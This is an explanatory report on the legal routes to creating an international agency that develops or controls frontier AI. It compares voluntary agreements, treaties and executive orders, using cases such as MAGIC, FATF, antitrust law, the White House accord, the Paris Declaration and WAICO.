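# Creating a global AI development agency by voluntary agreement, treaty or national executive order

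## What the agency would do and what each legal instrument can create

A global AI development agency would be an international body that, on behalf of many states, develops frontier AI or decides who may develop it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. No such agency exists. Proposals for one mostly cover what it should do, including which models it would train, who could join and how it would protect its work from theft. They cover much less about the legal act that would create it. States could found the agency by voluntary agreement or by treaty, or a single government could make a start by issuing an executive order to its own administration. It is an open question which of these could produce such an agency, and the answer depends a good deal on how much power the agency is supposed to have.

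The idea arises because a few companies in two countries build nearly all frontier AI, while its risks cross borders. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, publishes a yearly count of "notable" models from the database of the research group Epoch AI. The institute's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 50 such models from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea for 2025. The online edition lists 59 from the United States and 35 from China, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models. No other country comes close in either count. Industry produced 87 of the 95 models in the first count, and academia produced one. OpenAI alone released 19.

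The effects are harder to contain. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point out that people can use an AI product from across a border, and that an accident or misuse can do damage in a country that had no say over the model. Even a state that regulated its own developers perfectly could be harmed by AI developed elsewhere. States also have a reason to regulate less strictly, since strict rules at home may give a rival the lead. By September 2026, world leaders had raised this worry at the United Nations, calling for the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to be reined in. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

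### From setting standards to building alone

An international body for AI could have very little power or a great deal. The weakest kind publishes standards for building and testing models and leaves it to states and companies to follow them. An inspecting body can also check whether they do. A licensing body decides who may train or release a model above some level. A joint developer builds frontier AI with money and chips from its members, while companies and other states continue to build their own. An exclusive developer also builds frontier AI, but its members forbid everyone else to build above a set level.

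Most existing bodies do no more than set standards, and many of those standards are only principles. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the G7 and the UN's telecommunication agency working on consensus, and two engineering standards organisations writing norms. They listed no international body that monitored compliance or developed frontier AI. The only effort they found to control inputs to AI was a set of national export controls on chips. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives a similar list: OECD principles, a UNESCO recommendation on ethics and a G7 code of conduct.

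The steps in between exist mainly as proposals, which Belfield (2025) puts in sequence in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. National governments would first require companies to report any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold, and might later require approval in advance. An International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonise and monitor the national regimes. A Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to any state whose regime the agency had not certified. Finally, a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies would conduct frontier training runs itself. It would start with a pilot, scale up, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries.

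That last sequence makes joint development hard to distinguish from exclusive development, because a partnership that absorbs its competitors becomes close to a sole developer, even if no founding document gave it that status. Belfield expects the whole path to take years or decades.

The debate over a global AI development agency concerns two powers, joint development and exclusive development. It also involves licensing, because an exclusive developer amounts to a licensing system with one licence. The idea is older than AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority. Current proposals vary widely. Bullock (2025), in *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence*, describes an agency with joint support from the UN and the engineers' association IEEE, alongside governments and companies. Forethought's *What an international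 project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) takes the satellite consortium Intelsat as its model. Others borrow from civil aviation, the physics laboratory CERN or arms control, though according to the review in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), many scholars think copying any one institution directly would be a mistake.

Some people who want a strong international regime don't want it to develop AI. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require each party to prohibit the development of superintelligence on its territory, and would not create a common project to develop it instead. Ho and colleagues answer "yes" to whether international standards would help make AI development safe, but only "maybe" to whether developing frontier AI internationally would.

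### The Multinational AGI Consortium

The clearest design for an exclusive developer is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The term has no settled definition, but one common definition is a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that auditing a finished model is too late, because a system can improve rapidly during training, so somebody must monitor the training and be able to abort it. They conclude that advanced development should take place in one facility, with a moratorium on it everywhere else.

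The first half of that argument is stronger than the second. Inspectors with the power to halt a training run could, in principle, work in several data centres at once. A single facility would also provide secrecy and end the race between developers.

Member states would enforce the moratorium by ordering cloud companies to refuse any training run above a computing threshold, and would verify one another's compliance. Hausenloy and colleagues think states need no new domestic monitoring system, since cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. This reasoning applies better to developers that rent their computers than to those that own them. Members would also trace advanced chips and use export controls to keep chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that don't join or that violate the moratorium.

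A fixed threshold would soon be outdated, as the three authors concede, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computation. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms account for much of that decline, the threshold has to keep falling, which increases the number of computers worth monitoring.

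Researchers at the facility would start by building systems that match the capabilities of existing models (GPT-4 was the example in 2023) and that they could show to be safe. They would then expand capabilities slowly, stopping whenever they could not demonstrate safety. Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with no internet connection, staff separated into compartments, background checks, "lifestyle monitoring", and the threat of prison for leaks. The site would be in a neutral and secure location. The fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, with somewhat less control.

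Membership would be open to every state, perhaps with the United States and China as first champions. Because openness makes secrecy harder, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest broad participation in the moratorium and narrow participation in the research. Members would share the scientific results at first, since adding a recipient takes almost no extra resources, and later the economic gains from general-purpose systems. A country with no frontier developer would receive these benefits in exchange for giving up work it was not doing.

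The paper explicitly leaves aside the hard questions of whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what legislation would enforce it. It suggests a rough sequence in which the United States and a few other countries that host most advanced development impose national moratoriums, which become the foundation for a treaty that creates MAGIC. Even the cleanest design on offer therefore needs two different legal instruments, and the paper does not explain how to obtain either. Miotti, who co-wrote it, has since put the emphasis on the prohibition. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. That fits the moratorium in the 2023 plan, but is harder to reconcile with a common project working towards ever more general systems.

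### Voluntary agreements, treaties and orders

A voluntary agreement is a commitment by states or companies that is not legally binding. Summit declarations and codes of conduct are usually voluntary agreements. Governments like them because they are quick. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) reports that in 2025 the United States told the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, that such instruments offer flexibility with minimal procedure. They have become so common that in 2022 Congress began requiring the State Department to hand over the texts of the significant ones. Companies can join them directly, as seven AI companies did when they agreed on safeguards with the Biden administration in July 2023.

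A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that binds its parties under international law. The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Article 2 defines a treaty, for the Convention's purposes, as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A charter, a protocol or an exchange of letters can therefore be a treaty, while a document called a declaration may not be one. Article 5 applies the same rules to treaties that create international organisations, such as the 2026 treaty for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

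States join treaties voluntarily, just as they join "voluntary" agreements. They often consent in two steps, first signing the treaty and later ratifying it, which is the act that accepts the obligations. Under the Vienna Convention, coercion by the threat or use of force is a ground for invalidating a treaty. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a treaty legally binds the states that have joined it. Article 26 requires parties to perform every treaty in force "in good faith", and Article 27 bars them from using their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that abandons its commitments under either kind of agreement may lose reputation or goodwill, but if the commitments are in a treaty, it has also broken the law.

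According to the International Trade Centre's summary, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, these rules arguably apply even to states that never joined the Convention, because the text largely codifies customary law, the unwritten rules that states already accept as binding. The United States has not joined the Convention.

An executive order is a directive issued under national law by a head of government to the national administration. It can use only powers that the constitution or a statute already gives. For the United States, the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders* traces that limit to *Youngstown*, a 1952 Supreme Court case in which Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. An order can set federal agencies to work the same day, but it imposes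 no duty on foreign governments.

An executive agreement is closer to a treaty than to an executive order. It is an international agreement that a US president concludes without the Senate's two-thirds vote. American law reserves the word "treaty" for agreements that go through that vote, but international law makes no such distinction, and a binding executive agreement commits the country just as firmly. The president still needs a legal basis, which must be an earlier treaty, legislation or the president's own constitutional powers, according to the chapter *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006) in the State Department's manual.

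The same manual lists considerations for choosing between the two procedures, including how far an agreement involves commitments or risks for the whole nation and whether it needs new legislation. These considerations leave room for argument, but both weigh heavily against a president acting alone to make an agreement that would shut down frontier training at American companies and move the work to an international facility.

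### Four questions for every route

The three legal instruments differ in what they can create. A treaty can found an international organisation directly. A voluntary agreement can set up a forum or a shared research programme, but a body that is to own property, employ people and sign contracts must be given legal form by other means. An executive order can create a national office, or a national project that other countries might later join.

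Whom each instrument binds matters more for AI than for warships or warheads, because companies build AI and a treaty's duties fall on states. Each party has to carry out its promise through domestic rules. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* notes that many treaties and executive agreements are not self-executing, meaning that Congress must pass a law before American courts can enforce them. A treaty founding MAGIC could therefore be in force while a laboratory in California legally continued training that the treaty prohibited, putting the United States in breach. A lawful executive order can bind that laboratory much faster, but it cannot bind one in Hangzhou.

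Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without its consent. The Convention presumes consent to a right, but a duty requires the state's express acceptance in writing. A treaty rule can also bind non-parties as customary law, but only once states generally recognise it as such. Hausenloy and colleagues write that all advanced development outside MAGIC would be illegal, but this can be true only in the member states. The moratorium becomes global if every country capable of frontier training joins, or if the members can keep chips from those that don't. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the first as the likely scenario, which assumes away much of the difficulty.

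The three instruments also differ in how they end. A party can leave a treaty only on the terms of the treaty or of the Convention. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains that an executive order has the force of law until a president, Congress or the courts undo it. One election may therefore be enough to end an agency created that way. A voluntary agreement lasts as long as its members choose to keep it.

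According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, most proposals to limit AI development foresee a point at which the limits lift, because broad restrictions also mean giving up the technology's benefits. MAGIC has no such end point, and its compute threshold is meant to fall over time. If the project succeeds, any future vote to dissolve it would require members to decide what to do with the most capable AI in the world.

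## The case for voluntary agreement

A treaty takes a long time to negotiate and ratify, and the companies that build frontier AI cannot be parties to one. A voluntary agreement avoids both problems. It creates no legal duty, so no parliament has to consent to it, and it can start as soon as governments and companies sign it. The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, and 47 days later nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on the safety of frontier models. Treaty negotiators would probably not have finished a first draft in that time.

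When a state joins a treaty, it still has to make its developers comply. If companies such as OpenAI and Google sign a voluntary agreement themselves, governments don't have to do this as long as the companies keep their word. Signatories can also revise a voluntary agreement at their next meeting, whereas states often have to ratify a treaty amendment. This matters for rules such as a compute threshold, which would need to be lowered often.

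Even if a voluntary promise is weaker than a law, it can come first and show lawmakers what is workable, and this has already happened on a small scale. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish, by February 2025, frameworks setting out which risks from their models they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined, but by December 2025 the AI evaluator METR counted only twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so it could keep the promise without ever holding back a model.

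By then, however, California's SB 53 required large developers to publish such a framework. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks Congress to build a federal law from what SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have in common.

### Founding a body by declaration

States can set up a working international body without a treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to combat money laundering through the declaration of their Paris summit in July 1989. The FATF still has no founding treaty, and its secretariat works from the OECD in Paris. Its members renewed its mandate for limited periods until 2019, when they made it open-ended.

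FATF members agree on recommendations, for example that banks must find out who their customers are. Each member puts the recommendations into its own law, and experts from other members then assess the result and publish a report. The members can move fast. They adopted recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, less than two months after the September 11 attacks.

The task force also puts pressure on countries that never joined it. In 2000 it began naming places that did not cooperate against money laundering. It now keeps a "grey list" of countries that are fixing weaknesses under its monitoring, and a "black list" of countries against which it asks everyone to take extra precautions. Listing creates no legal duty, but a bank in London or New York will check payments from a listed country more closely and may refuse the business. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, in a 2021 working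 paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. More than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the recommendations, most of them through regional bodies.

An AI task force could work in much the same way. It would publish standards for training frontier models, assess how well each country enforces them, and list the countries that let developers ignore them. But being on a FATF list hurts a country because FATF's members host the main financial centres. An AI task force would need similar leverage, probably over chips and cloud computing, which would be hard to get without the United States.

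FATF also sets financial standards without having to run a bank, whereas an agency that develops AI would have to run data centres. A summit declaration cannot make the agency a legal entity, so it would need an existing organisation to host it or a company to act for it.

### A consortium of companies

Companies can set up a joint body under national law without waiting for governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are already trying to do so. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays press reports that they hope to launch the authority by early 2027. It would write rules for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and qualifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

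The companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison is generous to their proposal, because US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA. It can fine them or bar them from the industry, and a federal regulator supervises it. The companies have not said what the AI authority could do to a member that broke its rules, let alone to a developer that never joined.

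A consortium that did more than set standards would run into antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, an approach called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification, usually including agreements to restrict output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that a pact among rivals to stop developing new models looks a lot like an agreement to restrict output. Good intentions may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an association of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public.

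The legal risk depends on the design of the pact. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it runs little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect the others to follow. A formal contract to pause is the riskiest version. Companies could instead sign separate contracts with one shared auditor, which is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still halt another's work. A pause will hold only with notification, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which are also good evidence of an illegal agreement.

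In September 2026 four consumers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI), alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

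Setting standards carries much less antitrust risk. Herbert Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, explains in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) that courts apply the rule of reason to genuine standards bodies and nearly always approve a reasonable process. Members may even agree not to deploy a product the body has found unsafe. A consortium could therefore probably keep a dangerous model off the market, which is a narrower power than stopping its training.

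Companies can also misuse standards bodies to block competitors. In one case Hovenkamp describes, makers of steel electrical conduit had their people in a fire-safety association vote against plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. Established AI developers might similarly be tempted to find a competitor's cheap model unsafe.

If the leading companies pooled all their models and researchers in one consortium, they would in effect be merging, and American law also restricts mergers that substantially lessen competition. If that consortium were the only developer at the frontier, it would end competition there.

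AI companies have asked Washington for an antitrust exemption, with little success. The Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though in milder terms. The experts most often preferred official guidance on what the law already allows. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests.

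### Section 708 of the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute better known for its compulsory powers over industry, might protect a consortium. Its section 708 lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors if the president first finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the president may then consult industry and approve an agreement that the companies make. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) help develop and monitor the agreement.

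A company that takes part gets a defence against antitrust suits, but not blanket immunity. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the 1991 amendment, the company has to prove its defence, which is available only if the president or a delegate authorised and actively supervised the agreement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws.

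Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is in force. Congress set most of the Act to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that this section has no expiry date. FEMA, the US disaster agency, used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Roque (2026), in *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who hoped agreements under Section 708 would let defence suppliers "essentially collude" on supply-chain problems.

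The section probably suits an agreement to develop AI jointly better than an agreement to slow down. Its title refers to preparedness programmes and to expanding production capacity and supply, and a shared project to build AI for national defence could qualify. An agreement to build less fits that wording less easily, though a lawyer might argue that protecting the country from dangerous AI is a form of preparedness. Either kind of agreement would need the president's support, and neither would be protected by an American statute from competition authorities in the EU or China.

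### The White House accord and the Paris Declaration

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that other guests at the White House lunch that day, including Palantir's Alex Karp, did not sign.

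The accord describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

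No public authority receives the reports, an objection Görgen (2026) raises in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, and none can impose sanctions. Trump called the accord "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break it but did not say what they would be.

A company that breaks a public promise may still face some legal risk, since American regulators can act against firms that deceive the public. This risk gives the accord slightly more force than its text does, and may also make companies more careful about what they promise. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they are telling Congress and regulators.

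The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If officials agree with Sacks, they may have less reason to legislate, and the accord could delay the law it was supposed to lead to.

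The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 covers more ground and puts governments and companies in the same text. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories make three main commitments:

- They will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.
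- They accept responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose the capabilities and known risks of their models, and will build in ways to shut down models under their control, including during training.
- They will share information, report incidents and set up early warning systems. Governments will also offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The nine governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither the United States nor China signed, although their companies build most frontier models. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this declaration and the White House accord.

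The declaration cites the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, an appeal for stronger oversight, as groundwork. Some of its wording is very cautious. For example, the signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of serious incidents.

None of these agreements pools development or forbids anyone to build AI. The Seoul promise comes closest to a prohibition, but each company decides when it applies. In Paris, developers promised to be able to stop a training run, but they gave nobody else the power to order a stop. OpenAI, which signed all three, had said in June 2026 that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

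### Why a company would hand over its models

To create a global AI development agency by voluntary agreement, a leading company would have to give up its models, or at least the right to build the next ones, which is a much larger concession than letting in an auditor. According to Basu, at the time of the accord Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Investors presumably pay such prices because they expect the companies to own what they build.

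Advocates answer that the companies fear the race but can't leave it individually. Felstead notes that Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July 2026, employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to check that any slowdown is real and that no company is exempt from the rules (Fortune, 2026). Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the letter, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

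If the companies mean this, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each would rather stop racing if it can be sure the others will too. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each would do better by racing whatever the others did. The companies therefore wouldn't have to be forced to stop, but they would need a way to check on one another. A joint agency would let them do this very thoroughly, since all the work would happen in the same place.

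Outsiders cannot easily tell which game the companies are playing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Security Council on 23 September that the company would slow down. Six days later, OpenAI announced a range of products designed to make its AI more capable and independent. The two may be consistent, since releasing products is not the same as training a stronger model, but a competitor would want more evidence than Altman's word.

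Even a sincere offer to pause commits a company to much less than handing over its models would. A company that pauses keeps its models and researchers and can start again if a rival cheats, but it cannot really take back its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, once it has given them to an agency. OpenAI once went further than offering to pause. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But that promise applies only when another project is ahead, and an agency needs the leading company to join.

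In return, an agency could offer companies a share of its profits, access to its models and chips, or the antitrust protection that comes with government sponsorship. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns, so their boards would have some freedom to accept. Google and Meta have ordinary corporate boards. Paying shareholders in full would cost more than $3 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI alone. The last company to join would probably ask for the most, because if it stayed out while the others stopped, it would be the only company still developing frontier models.

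## The case for a treaty

A company that wants to stop racing cannot make its competitors stop. A government can order every developer on its territory to stop at the same time, so no single company can hold out for the highest price. But the same problem arises between governments, because one that restrains its own companies has no assurance that a rival will do the same.

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which gives rough estimates of how quickly others would catch up if the leading countries paused AI development. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably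 catch up in a couple of years. Supporters of a treaty conclude that states should limit themselves together. A treaty lets several governments accept the same duty at the same time, and each can make its consent conditional on the others'.

The Paris Declaration created no such duty. *Institutional Governance Mechanisms of Contemporary Regulatory Treaties*, a discussion paper on rules for pandemics, asks "why bother to conclude treaties that would not bind the parties?" Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious enough breach by one party can also entitle others to suspend their own duties. A state that had stopped training large models could therefore resume if a rival committed such a breach.

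States sometimes break binding treaties. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme for about two decades. That convention had no inspectors. Supporters of an AI treaty want it to include inspection from the start. Foreign inspectors would need a right of entry to data centres that the host government could not lawfully withdraw at will, and a treaty can provide one.

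A treaty, unlike a summit declaration, can make an AI agency a legal person and oblige each member to pay a fixed share of its costs every year. It can also grant the agency immunities, so that the host country's police may not search its buildings and local courts may not hear cases against it without its consent. Without these immunities, the country hosting the agency's computers might need only a court order to obtain the world's most capable model.

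Immunity may also leave people whom the agency harms with nowhere to sue. After UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, victims sued the UN in New York. An American appeals court ruled in 2016 that the UN was immune.

Rival powers have already used a treaty to found a joint developer, though not for AI. In 2006 China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed an agreement to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The agreement gave the ITER Organization legal personality and immunities, and members supply most of the reactor's parts instead of cash. ITER is a good precedent for the legal form of an AI agency, but its politics were easier, because no member had to close a trillion-dollar industry at home to join and nobody expected the reactor to give its owner a military advantage within a few years. ITER is also many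 years late, and such a delay would do more harm to a project trying to stay ahead of private laboratories than to a fusion experiment.

Supporters also argue that a treaty organisation is fairer because it can give a vote to countries that have no frontier developer. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres making this argument in Shanghai in July 2026: "Every nation needs a seat at the table." Guterres was there to welcome a new AI cooperation organisation, which is so far the best test of what states will agree to.

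### Founding the World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 26 July 2025, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. An agreement was ready for signature less than a year later. By comparison, ASIL Insights (2025) reports that negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, which World Health Organization members adopted in 2025, needed thirteen formal rounds. WAICO moved faster, probably in large part because it requires so little of its members and a single country designed it.

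Representatives of 29 countries then signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more signed at the end of the month, several through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

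China calls all the signatories founding members, but under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification has few obligations. It must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, at least until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, but it does not yet have to pay contributions or carry out decisions.

China's legislature voted to ratify WAICO's founding agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to do so (Cao and Sun, 2026, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization*). The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

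Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean who analyses the agreement article by article, thinks this number is so low that it could cause trouble. A Council of all members makes the decisions. It needs two-thirds of them present and tries to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With only three members, two would be a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. WAICO would then be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

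The problem shrinks as more states join. If all 38 founding members ratify, a quorum will be 26, and 18 votes will carry a decision at a meeting of that size. That is still fewer than half the members, but no state could decide anything alone. China has one vote, like every other member, although it hosts the headquarters and has done the most to create the organisation.

Once the agreement enters into force, the Council has to meet, elect a chairperson and adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations. The agreement leaves much of the detail to these documents. Under the agreement, members will pay annual contributions on a scale that uses their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and may also consider their level of development. The Council may accept money from companies, individuals and other governments, provided it doesn't distort WAICO's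 purposes. The organisation may also earn revenue from joint projects.

Funding like the Universal Postal Union's suits a secretariat that holds meetings and runs training courses. An agency developing frontier AI would need tens of billions of dollars, and ordinary membership fees have never raised close to that much for a scientific organisation. CERN, the European physics laboratory and one of the best-funded examples, has an annual budget of somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs.

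### What WAICO can and cannot do

Magliveras lists WAICO's functions from Article 3: to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help countries build their own capacity, coordinate strategies and technical standards, support scientific cooperation, promote global governance in line with the UN's work, and cooperate with other organisations. WAICO does not develop frontier AI or decide who may, and its functions do not include inspecting laboratories, setting compute thresholds or approving training runs. On the scale from setting standards to building alone, it is near the standards-setting end.

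Two of the agreement's features conflict with the idea of an exclusive developer. It covers only civilian AI, a limit that Indonesia's government also mentioned when it joined, according to MLex's *Indonesia joins global AI cooperation organization as founding member* (2026). Military laboratories could therefore train whatever models they liked. Members are also to encourage an open-source ecosystem, in which developers publish their models for anyone to use and modify, whereas an agency that alone held the most capable models would have to prevent their publication.

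The agreement lets the Council create subsidiary bodies. Together with the article on scientific cooperation, this power might be enough to set up a shared research laboratory that members could choose to join. A ban on everyone else's training runs would need a stronger legal basis. Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. But a power to "align and coordinate" national rules is a weak basis for closing a company's data centre, and governments that thought they had joined a development organisation would have good reason to object. Members that want an exclusive developer would probably need to negotiate a new treaty or a far-reaching amendment.

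The larger obstacle is that the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and all the members of the European Union stayed out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, lists the 37 countries that had signed by early August, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan and Iran. Of the three countries with the largest numbers of notable AI models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, only China signed.

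SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and people, but notes that most have limited technical capabilities. Such a membership suits an organisation for sharing the benefits of AI, but the members other than China have few frontier training runs that they could agree to limit.

Some of the absentees already have their own rules, and Magliveras expects that several will never join. Ludovika, a Hungarian university publisher, notes that official statements about WAICO did not discuss human rights beyond the "safe use of AI", while the Council of Europe based its AI treaty on them. It may be easier to found a second organisation than to persuade either group to join the other's.

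### Who has to ratify before anyone is bound

WAICO can begin operating after only three ratifications, even if no important state has joined. The same rule would undermine an agency with power over frontier AI, because the first states to ratify would restrict themselves while their rivals carried on.

Negotiators can avoid this by naming the states that must ratify a treaty before it takes effect, but any of those states can then block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44. Some, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, so its ban on testing is still not in force. Its preparatory commission has nevertheless built and operated a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions. Inspectors for an AI treaty could likewise learn to monitor data centres before any limit applied.

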